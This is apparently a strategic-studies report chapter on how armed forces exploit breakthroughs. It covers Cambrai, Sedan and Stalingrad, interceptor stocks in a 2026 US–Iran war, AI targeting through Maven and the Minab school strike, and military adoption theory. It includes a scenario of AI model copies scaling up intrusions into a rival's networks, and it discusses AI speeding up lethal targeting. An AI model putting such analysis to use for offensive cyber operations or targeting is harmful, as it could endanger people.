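The diversion and the disbelief together explain most of what happened. Falkenhayn had a limited number of divisions and sent the spare ones to Galicia, where an offensive that began on 2 May eventually drove the Russians out of Poland. He wasted the surprise of the gas, but given what he knew in April, it is hard to call his decision a blunder.

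Other commanders face the same problem. A sensible commander does not set aside scarce troops for an untested weapon, so its first use, when surprise is greatest, is likely to have the fewest reserves to follow it up.

### Tanks at Cambrai

At Cambrai, in northern France, the British did have a second force. On 20 November 1917 General Julian Byng's Third Army attacked on a six-mile front with 476 tanks, 378 of them fighting tanks and the rest for jobs such as carrying supplies and clearing wire. Its 1,003 guns had not fired the usual long bombardment, so the Germans had no warning. A cavalry corps of five divisions was waiting to ride through the gap and cut off Cambrai, and another corps was to follow and secure the ground.

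The first day went extremely well by the standards of that war. The tanks opened about 350 lanes through the barbed wire, according to *Failing to Exploit Success* (Prescott, 2018), a study written at the US Army's staff college. By 11.30 a.m. the British held nearly all of the trench system on that front, part of the Hindenburg Line, Germany's strongest defences in the west. By the afternoon they had advanced several miles.

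The attackers failed at one important place, the ridge and village of Flesquières. Major General Harper, whose division attacked it, kept his infantry some 400 metres behind the tanks because he distrusted them. He also waited an hour before the second stage of his attack, to keep to the timetable. The Germans used the hour to bring up field guns behind the ridge. Machine guns then stopped the infantry. The 70 tanks drove on alone, and the field guns destroyed 27 of them.

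By nightfall 179 of the 378 fighting tanks were out of action. Historians usually attribute 65 of these losses to German fire, 71 to mechanical failure and 43 to getting stuck, so almost two thirds had causes other than enemy fire. Byng had assigned 324 tanks to the two attacking corps, which left only 54 in reserve.

The cavalry achieved almost nothing that day. Only its commander, Lieutenant General Kavanagh, could send it forward, and his headquarters was nearly six miles from the fighting. The generals whose troops had opened the gap had no authority over the cavalry. Smoke and broken telephone lines delayed reports, while guns, supplies, engineers and horses crowded onto a few poor roads. At Masnières the main canal bridge collapsed under a tank. A squadron of Canadian cavalry crossed the canal nearby, found that nobody was following, and had to fight its way back.

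A British patrol found no Germans on Bourlon Ridge, the high ground Haig most wanted. The commander of the nearest division did not take it, because the Germans still held Flesquières on his flank.

German reinforcements arrived by rail. The first units of a division from the Russian front had reached Cambrai the night before the attack, by luck, and four more divisions had reached Bourlon by 23 November. The British attacked the ridge that day with 36 tanks and kept trying until 27 November. By then they held a bulge nine miles wide and four miles deep, with too few troops to defend it. On 30 November the Germans counter-attacked with eighteen divisions and advanced up to three miles on the southern side. The British withdrew in early December and kept about two miles of ground in the north. They had lost about 44,000 men and the Germans about 53,000.

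In *The Anatomy of a Missed Opportunity*, Perdue reports Bryn Hammond's argument that the British lacked the resources for what they attempted. J. F. C. Fuller, a staff officer of the Tank Corps, had proposed a limited raid, and his superiors turned it into a full offensive. Haig had also just sent five divisions to Italy. Prescott instead blames the plan and the command arrangements. He argues that Byng never made sure anyone had worked out how the cavalry would pass through the infantry, and that he let the cavalry operate under different rules from everyone else.

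Prescott explains 20 November better than Hammond does. Two corps, the cavalry and the reserve, were almost unused that night, which was one of Haig's reasons for continuing the offensive. Hammond's argument fits the next ten days better, because by 30 November Byng had no reserves left to meet the German attack.

It is less certain that the cavalry could have won the battle if it had arrived in time. Fuller later claimed it could have cleared Bourlon in thirty minutes, but he was a tank enthusiast with a low opinion of the cavalry's commanders. Men on horses were easy targets for machine guns, and they would soon have faced fresh German divisions. Prescott was also looking for planning lessons for today's US Army, which may have led him to blame planning too much.

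### Soviet deep operations

Soviet officers made the follow-up force part of the plan. Vladimir Triandafillov set out much of the theory in *The Nature of the Operations of Modern Armies* (1929), Marshal Mikhail Tukhachevsky promoted it, and the Red Army wrote it into its field regulations in 1936. The doctrine, called deep operations, gives breaking in and breaking out to different troops:

1. Rifle divisions with massed artillery and supporting tanks open a gap in the defences.
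2. A mobile group of tanks, motorised infantry and sometimes cavalry waits close behind. It stays out of the first assault if possible, and has its own objective far in the enemy's rear.
3. Aircraft, long-range guns and sometimes parachute troops attack the defender's reserves and railways while the mobile group advances.
4. More infantry follows to hold the ground and deal with the enemy troops left behind.

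The second step shortens the attacker's journey to the gap and the third lengthens the defender's, which helps the attacker get there first. The mobile group's commander also knows in advance where to go, so he needs a telephone line to headquarters less.

Stalin had Tukhachevsky shot in 1937, and the army largely abandoned the doctrine until the war forced it to relearn the method. The method worked at Stalingrad. On 19 November 1942 Soviet rifle divisions attacked the Romanian army north-west of the city. They had not fully broken through by midday, so the local commander sent in his two tank corps early to complete the breakthrough. On 22 November a detachment from one of them seized a bridge over the Don near Kalach, far behind the front. A day later the northern force met another that had broken through from the south. Together they surrounded between 250,000 and 300,000 German and allied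 soldiers. Other Soviet troops stopped a relief attempt in December, and the last of the trapped army surrendered in February.

The defenders at Stalingrad were unusually weak, however. The Romanians had few guns that could stop a tank, and the German armoured reserve behind them was in poor condition. Six days after that attack began, the Red Army used much the same method near Rzhev, west of Moscow, against a German army with several armoured divisions close by. The Germans closed the gaps and cut off some of the Soviet mobile forces, and the Red Army suffered more than 200,000 casualties and gained almost no ground. A well-planned follow-up force can still fail if the defender has strong reserves near the gap.

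### Missiles and interceptors

Even when an armed force has an advantage in AI, much of its reserve still consists of munitions. AI helped the United States find targets faster in its 2026 war with Iran, but the United States still needed a bomb or a missile to hit each one. It also needed interceptors, missiles that shoot down other missiles, to protect its bases and allies from retaliation while it kept attacking.

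American forces had started to run down their interceptors the year before, during the twelve-day war between Israel and Iran in June 2025. They fired more than 150 THAAD interceptors, which destroy ballistic missiles near the end of their flight, and about 80 SM-3s, which are launched from ships. These figures come from *The Depleting Missile Defense Interceptor Inventory*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The United States had received 534 THAAD interceptors in all. Its eight batteries hold 48 each, or 384 in total, which left 150 for reloading, so the war used up roughly the whole spare stock. The study projected no new deliveries to American forces until April 2027, because the factory was filling foreign orders.

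The next war began at the end of February 2026. Small Wars Journal and the Libertarian Institute's *US Used Over Half of Its Advanced Missile Interceptors During Iran War* (2026) report CSIS's April estimates, which cover the 39 days before a ceasefire. Stars and Stripes (2026) gives the July estimates, made after fighting had resumed.

| Interceptor | Stock before the war | Fired in the first 39 days | Left in late July |
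|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot | 2,330 | 1,060 to 1,430 | 759 to 827 |
| THAAD | 360 (later revised to 452) | up to 290 | 234 to 278 |
| SM-3 | 410 | up to 250 | no figure |
| SM-6 | 1,160 | up to 370 | no figure |

The true numbers are secret, and the estimates conflict. Cohen, Sciutto and Britzky (2026), in *US military has used up nearly 80% of key missile interceptors*, cite officials who say the US has used nearly four fifths of its THAAD interceptors. That would leave about 90 of the 452, far fewer than CSIS estimated in July. The same officials say the US has used only about half of its Patriot interceptors. American forces also drew down their attack missiles, firing more than 850 Tomahawk cruise missiles and more than 1,000 air-launched JASSMs in the first 39 days, according to a CSIS count reported by Fox News.

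Replacing them will take years. The Pentagon was receiving about 15 Tomahawks and 20 Patriots a month, according to NDTV Profit's *US Faces Missile Shortage as Iran War Depletes Arsenal*. At those rates, replacing the 850 Tomahawks would take nearly five years, and replacing the Patriots would take four to six. Military Times' *‘Race of attrition’* (2026) notes that the manufacturer agreed in January to gradually raise output to about 2,000 Patriots a year. Production should therefore speed up, but this reserve still has to exist before the war starts.

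The shortage may already have limited what the United States could do with its lead. At the start of August 2026, President Trump called off large strikes on Iran that he had been about to launch. Cohen and colleagues report that military advisers' warnings about the stocks helped persuade some of the president's most hawkish advisers. But a senior official told them that Trump changed his mind after Gulf allies said they feared retaliation against their oil and gas facilities. These reasons overlap, because the allies were also worried about running out of interceptors. The White House and the Pentagon denied any shortage, and analysts told ABC News that the country could still escalate to full-scale war (*Crucial US missile stockpiles 'extremely low', official says*, 2026).

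The United States faced a dilemma like Falkenhayn's in its war with Iran. It had moved long-range missiles from the Pacific to the Middle East, according to an analyst in Jewish Insider's *As Iran war depletes U.S. missile stocks* (2026), and each one it fired at Iran left one fewer for a possible war with China. James Regens, writing for Centrum Balticum, argues that a force has to solve three problems together: having enough weapons, being able to replace them, and using AI to find targets quickly. Better targeting can reduce the number of missiles wasted, but if it mainly produces more targets, the force will run out of missiles sooner.

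### Trained users and spare computing power

A cyber attack needs a reserve of people to follow it up. Imagine that an agency's model breaks into 500 of a rival's networks in a week, and that the agency has 50 operators who can each exploit two networks a week. The operators would need five weeks to exploit all 500. If the rival finds and repairs the flaws in two weeks, they will have exploited only 200. It would be too late to hire and train more operators after the first success, just as it was too late for Byng to train more tank crews on 21 November.

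If AI agents can do the operators' work, the reserve becomes computing power. Each copy of a trained model has the same skills without further training, so the number of copies depends on how many chips are free to run them. Suppose a company's chips could run 200,000 copies of its best model at once, but customers and research use 90% of that capacity. The company has an uncommitted reserve of 20,000 copies. It could free more by cutting off customers or stopping research, but it would lose money and perhaps part of its lead.

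A government might be able to use far fewer than 20,000 copies. If secrecy rules allow it to run the model only in one secure data centre with room for 1,000 copies, it has a reserve of 1,000 until someone changes the rules or builds more room. The other 19,000 are like the cavalry at Cambrai, which could not reach the gap. An agency that expects to need them has to arrange the contracts, security clearances and legal authority beforehand.

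In other ways computing power is unlike any reserve that Byng or Falkenhayn had. Chips don't get tired and, unlike interceptors, can be used again the next day. The same chips can work on one network in the morning and another on a different continent in the afternoon. An actor with plenty of secure computing power could therefore follow up many successes at once, and start within minutes.

The defender's reserve can be just as fast. At Ypres the Allies had to march men to the gap and spread them along several kilometres. A software company can use AI to write a patch for a flaw, then send the same patch to every customer. The patch protects only the machines that install it, and many owners take weeks to do that. More computing power helps the attacker most during those weeks.

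Running more copies of the model also does little to hold a gain outside computer networks. If an attack shuts down a rival's air defences for three days, the attacker needs aircraft, missiles or a negotiator with a clear demand ready in that time. A thousand more copies would not make up for missiles the attacker had already fired somewhere else.

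## What happens when AI speeds up one part of an operation

Many people expect AI to help armed forces mainly by making them faster. Speed helps because a small reserve that arrives in time is worth more than a large one that arrives late. The relevant measure is tempo, which is how quickly an actor completes whole cycles of observing, deciding and acting compared with its opponent. An air force that takes ten hours from spotting a target to checking the damage has a high tempo against an enemy that needs two days to react, but a low tempo against one that needs an hour. It can also raise its tempo by slowing the enemy down.

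### The crossing of the Meuse in May 1940

When Germany invaded France in 1940, it turned a breach into a victory by acting faster than the Allies. The Allies had more tanks, and many French tanks had thicker armour. But German tanks had radios, which most French tanks lacked, and German commanders led from near the front and could act on their own judgement.

Germany attacked the Netherlands and Belgium on 10 May, and the best Allied divisions moved north to meet the invasion. Meanwhile seven of Germany's ten armoured divisions drove through the Ardennes, wooded hills that the French expected to slow an army. General Heinz Guderian's corps reached the River Meuse at Sedan on the evening of 12 May. French commanders thought he would need several days to bring up heavy artillery. Guderian used bombers instead, sent infantry across in rubber boats the next afternoon, and had a bridge ready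 for his tanks that night.

The French had troops nearby to close the gap. On the evening of 13 May they assigned two infantry regiments and two battalions of light tanks to a counter-attack, but the first units did not set out until the next morning. By then German tanks had crossed, and they reached the high ground first. A French armoured division was supposed to attack later that day, but its commanders spread it out to defend the area instead.

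Guderian left part of his force to guard the gap and turned the rest west. His tanks reached the Channel coast, more than 200 km away, on 20 May and cut off the Allied armies in the north. France signed an armistice on 22 June.

The plan could easily have failed. Political scientist Alex Weisiger (2025) points out in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* that the Allies could have surrounded the attackers if they had understood the plan sooner and sent forces back towards the Ardennes. On the way to the Meuse, thousands of German vehicles queued on a few forest roads, where bombers could have hit them. Later the tanks were far ahead of the infantry that was supposed to protect their flanks, so Guderian's superiors ordered him to stop on 17 May. He offered to resign, then carried on under the pretext of reconnaissance. He was also lucky that the French had sent their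 mobile reserve to the Netherlands.

On 24 May the Germans halted their own advance. Their leading tanks were about 15 km from Dunkirk, the last port through which the British could easily escape, when Hitler confirmed the order. Many tanks had broken down, the ground ahead was marshy, a British counter-attack at Arras had alarmed the German command, and Hermann Göring had promised that his air force could destroy the trapped forces. Hitler lifted the order two days later, but the Allies had used the time to organise a defensive line around the port. By 4 June ships had evacuated about 338,000 soldiers. Germany controlled France for four years, but Britain stayed in the war.

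The Germans had shortened every step of the cycle. Radios sped up reporting, commanders at the front sped up decisions, and bombers removed the wait for artillery. An army with the same radios would have gained much less if its officers had waited for written orders.

### Amdahl's law

Computer engineers have a formula for this problem. In 1967 Gene Amdahl, who designed mainframe computers at IBM, argued that adding processors helps a program only as far as its work can be split between them. The argument applies to any process with several steps. If a share *p* of the total time becomes *s* times faster and the rest does not change, then

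*overall speed-up = 1 / [(1 − p) + p/s]*

Suppose a strike cycle takes ten hours, of which choosing and checking the target takes three, or 30%. AI makes that step 50 times faster, so it now takes under four minutes. Approving the strike, loading weapons, flying and assessing the damage still take seven hours. The new cycle takes (0.7 + 0.006) of the old time, so it is 1 / (0.7 + 0.006), or about 1.4, times as fast.

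| Change | Length of cycle | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 h | 1 |
| Targeting 50 times faster | 7 h 4 min | 1.42 |
| Targeting instantaneous | 7 h | 1.43 |
| Everything except targeting twice as fast | 6 h 30 min | 1.54 |
| Targeting 50 times faster, everything else twice as fast | 3 h 34 min | 2.81 |

After the first improvement in targeting AI, further improvements can add almost nothing to the speed of the whole operation. Doubling the speed of the routine steps would shorten the operation more than making targeting instantaneous.

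Amdahl's law describes one job from start to finish, but a large air campaign handles many jobs at once, like a factory. Staff prepare tomorrow's targets while aircraft hit today's, so the slowest stage sets the number of strikes per day. If analysts can prepare 1,000 targets a day but aircraft can hit only 400, raising the analysts' output to 5,000 adds no strikes.

The time per target still matters when the target can move. Suppose a missile launcher will drive away 40 minutes after a drone spots it, and an aircraft needs 20 minutes to reach it. If analysis takes 30 minutes, the aircraft arrives ten minutes too late. If analysis takes one minute, it arrives with 19 minutes to spare.

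### Maven and the air campaign in Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American staff handled much of the targeting with the Maven Smart System, which Palantir built for the Pentagon. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains how the system works. Maven combines data from drones, satellites, radar, intercepted signals and documents. By 2024, US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, was drawing on 179 sources. Computer-vision models search the images and draw a box around each possible target. A user selects one, compares the available aircraft and weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, orders the attack, and watches the result. Language models, chiefly Anthropic's Claude, answer questions about the data, look for patterns across thousands of detections and suggest courses of action.

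Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed the Maven project, said that analysts used to spend about 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. If that is right, Amdahl's law implies that software that collected the data instantly would make the analyst's part of the work about 33 times faster. CSIS reports that in exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

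The most quoted figures come from an official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images for the government. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) reports that the number of targets processed per day rose from fewer than 100 to 1,000 with computer vision, then to 5,000 after Claude was added to the system. CSIS traces the last, fivefold gain to an anonymous official in Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, so it is one person's estimate. Claude may also not be the only model that contributed to the war's pace. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Says Elon Musk's Grok Helped Deliver 2,000 Iran Strikes* reports that, according to the Pentagon, Grok, a rival model, helped with 2,000 strikes in 96 hours.

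The official's figure of 5,000 targets a day measures how fast staff can process targets. American forces struck far fewer, hitting more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. To process a target, analysts have to identify it, locate it and put it forward. To strike it, the force also needs a commander's approval, an aircraft or launcher, a weapon, and time to reach the target. Planners may also reject a processed target or save it for another day.

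If the figures are roughly comparable, the last fivefold gain had little effect on the number of strikes, because at 1,000 a day, staff could already prepare about three times as many targets as the force hit on an average day. Faster processing probably mattered most for moving targets. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, counted 4,000 "dynamic" targets, which appeared when aircraft were already in the air (Lopez, 2026, *Epic Fury quelled for now, objectives accomplished, U.S. forces remain ready*). It would have mattered least for the 1,450 industrial targets listed in Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, because factories don't move.

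The starting figure of fewer than 100 a day is also doubtful. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) describes the first day's tempo as more than double that of the opening phase in Iraq in 2003. If so, American staff could already handle a few hundred targets a day then, without Maven. The official's figure probably refers to a narrower process, perhaps the agency's own image analysis. CSIS calls the first day a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, which is hard to reconcile with a doubling.

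### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Counts of the dead range from just over 150 to at least 175, most of them children. President Trump initially blamed Iran. In March, a preliminary Pentagon investigation found that the United States was responsible and that Central Command had used outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to news reports collected in The Week's *Inquiry blames US for deadly strike on Iran school*. The Pentagon had not released its full findings by late November.

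Officials involved in the investigation anonymously gave a longer account in the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The school stood on land that had once belonged to a neighbouring military compound. Satellite images show separate walls and entrances by 2017, and a football pitch and play markings in 2018. An American analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Staff entered the site into Maven with other potential targets, and it was among the recommended targets for the first day.

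The same officials blame haste and staff cuts. The administration wanted an overwhelming first strike, which left less time to check the target list. Much of the work of drawing up such lists now took several minutes, down from hours in earlier wars. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had also cut the Pentagon's civilian-protection teams by roughly 90%, and Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one. Nobody from that team reviewed the school. The officials do not know whether a review would have caught the error.

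How much AI contributed to the strike is disputed. Some of Central Command's staff relied on Maven to flag old or inconsistent information, though the officials could not explain why they expected this. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence of a fault in its software. It has since added a function that rechecks the intelligence behind a target. United Nations investigators concluded that the failure to verify the target was worse than negligence and found reasonable grounds to call the strike a war crime.

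Armed forces made this kind of mistake before they had AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because the CIA had put the intended target in the wrong place, and databases missed the error because they did not show the embassy's new location. The old data could have put the Minab school on a target list with or without Maven. But when software speeds up targeting, human checks take up a larger share of the time. In the ten-hour example above, a one-hour check goes from 10% of the cycle to 14%, so a commander in a hurry has more reason to skip it. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports a warning from Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, that AI which copies existing military tasks can speed up their errors too.

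John Arquilla (2026), in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, blames the US Air Force's obsession with tempo. He calculates that at about 500 targets a day, the average in the opening weeks, each target got just under three minutes of consideration. His estimate is too low because it assumes that one team considered every target in turn, when many people worked at the same time and months of planning had preceded the war. But the planners had years to notice the school, and the extra time did not help because the analyst's note never reached them.

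### What the faster strikes achieved

The US government considers the campaign a success. On 8 April, after the two sides agreed to a ceasefire, Hegseth said that American forces had achieved every objective on schedule. Caine reported that they had destroyed about 80% of Iran's air defence systems, sunk 150 ships and, with their partners, attacked about 90% of Iran's weapons factories. According to the War Department (the Pentagon's new name), Admiral Brad Cooper, head of Central Command, told the Senate in May that Iran would not be able to rebuild its missile and drone forces for years.

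Steckler, writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, disagrees and argues that AI has greatly increased the speed and scale of American air strikes in Iran but has neither brought strategic success nor changed how the United States fights. Steckler compares counting targets to counting the bombs dropped on Vietnam, a notoriously poor measure of progress. Steven Feldstein, also at Carnegie, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory".

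Later evidence mostly supports Carnegie's view. American intelligence agencies assessed in the spring that Iran still had about 70% of its prewar missiles and had regained access to 30 of its 33 missile sites along the Strait of Hormuz, according to a New York Times story summarised in i24NEWS's *US intelligence assesses Iran retains 70% of prewar missile stockpile*. Cooper told senators that the 70% figures were "not accurate", according to the Washington Examiner's *Iran’s capabilities ‘significantly degraded’ but still a threat to Strait of Hormuz*. But the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency had testified that Iran kept thousands of missiles and attack drones. In November American officials estimated that Iran still had up to 2,500 missiles, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran still has thousands of missiles despite war, US intelligence says*. By then the fighting had resumed,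 Iran was attacking American forces in the region, and few tankers dared to use the strait.

The government may well be right about the ships and factories, and some of that damage will last. But the United States also wanted to end the missile threat and reopen the strait, and nine months after the war began it had done neither. In this report's terms, it won a first success and has so far mostly stalled. Maven may still have helped, since a slower campaign might have achieved even less.

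The missile sites help explain why more speed did not bring more success. American planners were short of bunker-busting bombs and wanted to keep some for a possible war in Asia, so they tried to seal the entrances to many underground sites instead of destroying them. Iran regained access to most of them. Each sealed site could count as a target struck, but better targeting would not have kept it closed.

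Axios' *Top U.S. military commander in Middle East advised halting Hormuz bombing* (2026) reports that in July, after two weeks of renewed strikes around the strait, Cooper told his superiors that his forces had hit most of the designated targets there. He also thought the strikes had greatly reduced Iran's ability to attack ships. Preparing targets faster could not help much at that point, because the unsolved problem was how to get Iran to stop attacking ships.

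### Three limits on superhuman speed

Weisiger predicted this kind of trouble in a November 2025 essay, three months before the war. He argued that even an AGI that makes better and faster decisions than any human would win fewer decisive victories than people expect.

Weisiger's first reason is that opponents learn to be unpredictable. Suppose a defender has one reserve and can send it north or south. The attacker breaks through only if it strikes where the reserve is absent. If the defender decides by tossing a coin, even a perfectly intelligent attacker fails half the time. Game theorists call such a policy a mixed strategy. On this view, an AGI planning the 1940 campaign could have found the plan with the best odds, but that plan could still have failed.

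The argument holds for a single choice, but small advantages add up over the thousands of choices in a war. In 2017 the poker program Libratus lost many hands to four leading professionals but clearly beat them over 120,000 hands. A fast attacker can also avoid having to guess, because the defender's choice is secret only until the reserve starts to move. If the attacker sees it going north and can strike in the south before it turns round, unpredictability gives little protection. Mixed strategies therefore limit the benefit of intelligence much more than the benefit of speed.

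The second reason is that prepared defences are very hard to break. Modern firepower destroys forces that gather in one place, while defenders spread out, hide, and give up ground to gain time. An AGI might find the way through that loses the fewest troops and machines, but the attacker would still lose many. Defenders can use AI too. Weisiger adds that in cyber conflict, an AGI would have no reliable way into computers not connected to outside networks.

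"Reliable" matters here, because Stuxnet did reach such computers at Natanz, probably on USB drives. Sedan is a better counterexample on land. The French had built bunkers along the Meuse there, but many were unfinished and the troops were second-rate. The Germans broke through in a day because they had picked a weak point. An AI that is good at finding weak points could be dangerous even if it cannot defeat a strong defence.

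The third limit is resupply. Weisiger argues that whatever gives one side an advantage becomes the other side's main target, so an army using AGI would constantly have to replace its drones and other equipment. Its factories would then limit the pace of its operations. The Iran war provides good evidence for this limit. In 2026, the United States ran short of interceptors while its software could prepare more targets than its forces could strike.

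Even a quick battlefield victory may not bring the political result the winner wants. Mateusz and Weisiger both give Afghanistan and Iraq as examples, and Iran so far seems to be another.

### Speeding up the whole cycle

People who expect more from AI can object that Maven is a poor test, because it sped up only one part of an operation. *Agentic Warfare Is Here. Will America Be the First Mover?* (Jensen, Tadross and Strohmeyer, 2025) describes a future in which AI agents work on every part at once. Agents analysing intelligence would report changes in the enemy's behaviour to planning agents, which would revise the war plan in seconds instead of days or weeks. Other agents would order fuel and ammunition before the troops asked for them, assess the damage from each strike, and recommend the next one. Humans would supervise and make the decisions. Jensen and colleagues expect the first-mover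 advantage to be "overwhelmingly decisive at every level of warfare".

Two of the three are executives at Scale AI, an AI company that sells to the Pentagon, and they acknowledge their commercial interest. Their main evidence is an imagined scenario. But they are right that escaping the limit set by Amdahl's law requires raising *p*, the share of the cycle that AI can speed up. The Pentagon has begun trying to do this. Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026) reports that Maven's uses now include logistics, supply chains and budgeting.

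Jensen and colleagues put traditional Western decision cycles at 24 to 72 hours. Suppose an army takes 48 hours to decide on a move and 24 hours to carry it out. If AI cuts the decision to one hour, the whole cycle falls from 72 hours to 25, making the army almost three times as fast. That could well be decisive against an enemy that still needs 72 hours. At Sedan, for example, a single night was enough for the French to lose their best chance to close the gap.

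If the enemy has weaker AI that needs four hours to decide, the enemy's cycle is 28 hours and the leader is only 12% faster. An army with a perfect AI that decided instantly would still need 24 hours to move its troops, and would be about 17% faster than the enemy. Weisiger similarly says that armies could get many of the benefits of speed from AI well short of AGI.

Jensen and colleagues would dispute that moving and supplying an army must stay slow. They expect agents to outperform the best human scientists and invent new means of attack and defence, which could eventually speed up this physical work. Developing and fielding these inventions would take laboratories, factories and trained troops, so they could not help an army much in the first weeks of a lead. Superhuman speed should matter sooner in cyber operations, where almost every step can run on computers.

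## Why organisations are slow to absorb a new capability

Before software can speed up every step of an operation, someone must pay for it, decide which unit will own it, train its users, and change how the people around them work. Some armed forces do this in a year or two, while others never manage it. The best-known explanation is adoption-capacity theory, which Horowitz set out in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010).

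### Cost and reorganisation

Horowitz looks at how much an innovation costs and how much an organisation must change to use it. Cost mainly means the price of each ship, aircraft or warhead. Cost is a smaller obstacle when civilians also want the technology, because companies then develop it and spread it around the world. Only armed forces want stealth aircraft, so few countries have them.

An army can adopt a better radio without reorganising, but an innovation is much harder to adopt if it changes whom the army promotes or what it regards as its main job, especially if the officers in charge would lose status. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, Horowitz points out that every country in Europe had railways, rifles and the telegraph at about the same time in the mid-19th century. The Prussian army was the first to work out how to combine them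 to move and supply large forces quickly. Other armies copied it, but by then Prussia had turned a lead in organisation alone into a lasting gain by beating Austria and France and unifying Germany.

Combining the two obstacles gives four cases:

| | Little reorganisation | Much reorganisation |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap | Spreads quickly, so the first user's lead is short. Example: software that recognises objects in drone footage | Young or flexible groups adopt it and established ones often don't. Example: suicide bombing |
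| Expensive | Rich states adopt it and pull further ahead of the rest. Example: nuclear weapons | Very few adopt it, so the lead lasts longest. Example: carrier warfare |

An expensive innovation favours states that are already powerful, but one that requires reorganisation can handicap them, because they have the most invested in the old way of fighting. In his dissertation, *The diffusion of military power* (later a book of the same name), Horowitz argued that such an innovation can shift the balance of power towards smaller and nimbler actors. States that cannot adopt an innovation have other options, such as finding a countermeasure or an ally. Many countries that could have built nuclear weapons relied on American protection instead.

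Suicide bombing costs very little, but the Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA never adopted it, while al-Qaeda did. Horowitz attributes this to the older groups' established methods and the number of people who could veto a change. Other scholars think that groups which depend on popular support avoid tactics their supporters would find repugnant, and Horowitz accepts that this may matter too. Horowitz judges how rigid a group is by its age, but critics writing for the scholarly forum H-Diplo/ISSF argue that size would be a better measure.

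### Why so few navies have mastered the carrier

The aircraft carrier is the best case for the theory. The Royal Navy planned to use carriers to support its battleships, which made sense to admirals who had spent their careers in battleships. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships and expected to fight across the Pacific, far from airfields.

Attachment to the battleship is only a partial explanation. From 1918 to 1939 the Royal Air Force controlled the navy's aircraft, so few senior naval officers had experience of flying. British officers understood what carriers could do by November 1940, when 21 biplanes from HMS *Illustrious* crippled three Italian battleships at Taranto. The RAF's control of naval aircraft suggests that a badly drawn boundary between two services can do as much harm as conservative admirals.

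After 1945 every navy understood how carriers were used, but hardly any could operate one. The crew has to launch and recover aircraft from a moving ship and coordinate them with the rest of the fleet, which takes decades to learn. The Soviet Union tried for decades and failed. A Chinese company bought an unfinished Soviet carrier in 1998, and the Chinese navy put it into service in 2012 and had three carriers by the end of 2025. Most other countries didn't build carriers and bought submarines and anti-ship missiles to threaten them. The United States has therefore kept its lead in carriers for about eighty years.

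Horowitz's *AI and the Diffusion of Global Power* applies the same reasoning to AI. Software that helps analysts find targets in images is easy to adopt because the analysts keep their jobs and the air force keeps its structure. Replacing crewed fighters with swarms of cheap drones, with one pilot supervising many aircraft, would be far more disruptive for an air force run by fighter pilots. The US military has declined to fund the X-47B, an experimental drone that could take off from and land on a carrier by itself.

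Horowitz makes two exceptions to his forecast that military AI will give only a short lead. One is software for managing a whole battle, which a military could develop in secret and keep to itself for longer. The other is a general AI that could write other algorithms and work in many fields, which would also give its first owner a substantial advantage. He wrote this during the coronavirus pandemic, when such a system seemed remote. Frontier models now do much of what he described, so this second exception has become more important than his general forecast.

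### Ding on spreading a technology through an economy

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in *The Innovation Fallacy* (2024) that spreading a technology through a whole economy matters more than inventing it. He focuses mainly on general-purpose technologies such as electricity, which have uses in almost every industry.

Electricity shows why organisations take so long to absorb a new capability. Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, but around 1920 electric motors still supplied only about half the mechanical power in American factories. Owners at first replaced the steam engine with one large motor and kept the old system of shafts and belts. They gained much more once they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory floor. Ding argues that the country with many ordinary engineers who can make such changes gains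 the most, even if the most brilliant inventors live elsewhere.

Ding and Horowitz agree that inventing something first is not enough, but they disagree about who is at risk of losing their lead. Horowitz argues that the leading military is, because it has the most to unlearn. Ding argues that a leading economy may stay ahead if it has a broad base of skilled people. Both could be right about the United States, because American companies could use AI more widely than Chinese ones while the US Air Force resists replacing its pilots with AI.

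Ding's evidence comes from the few industrial revolutions that have occurred, and the process he describes takes decades. His evidence is a better guide to which country will be strongest in 2050 than to whether anyone can exploit a six-month lead.

### How innovation weakened British armour

Adopting a new capability can reduce an army's fighting power, as Kuo shows in *Dangerous Changes*. This is most likely when a state has taken on more commitments than it has the resources to meet. Its armed forces then gamble on a new capability that they hope will let them do more with less, and fund it by cutting older ones before they have good evidence that the new one works.

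Kuo's main case is the British army between the world wars, which pioneered armoured warfare while it had an empire to defend and little money. It formed armoured brigades made up almost entirely of tanks and expected them to fight with very little help from infantry or artillery. The German army also innovated, but it built on the methods it had developed by 1918. It put tanks, infantry, guns and engineers into the same divisions and motorised them all.

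The two armies met in North Africa in 1941. German commanders often drew British tanks towards hidden anti-tank guns, and the British had too few infantry and guns alongside their tanks to deal with this. In Operation Battleaxe that June, the British lost about 90 of their roughly 190 tanks in three days, some to breakdowns. The Germans permanently lost about a dozen.

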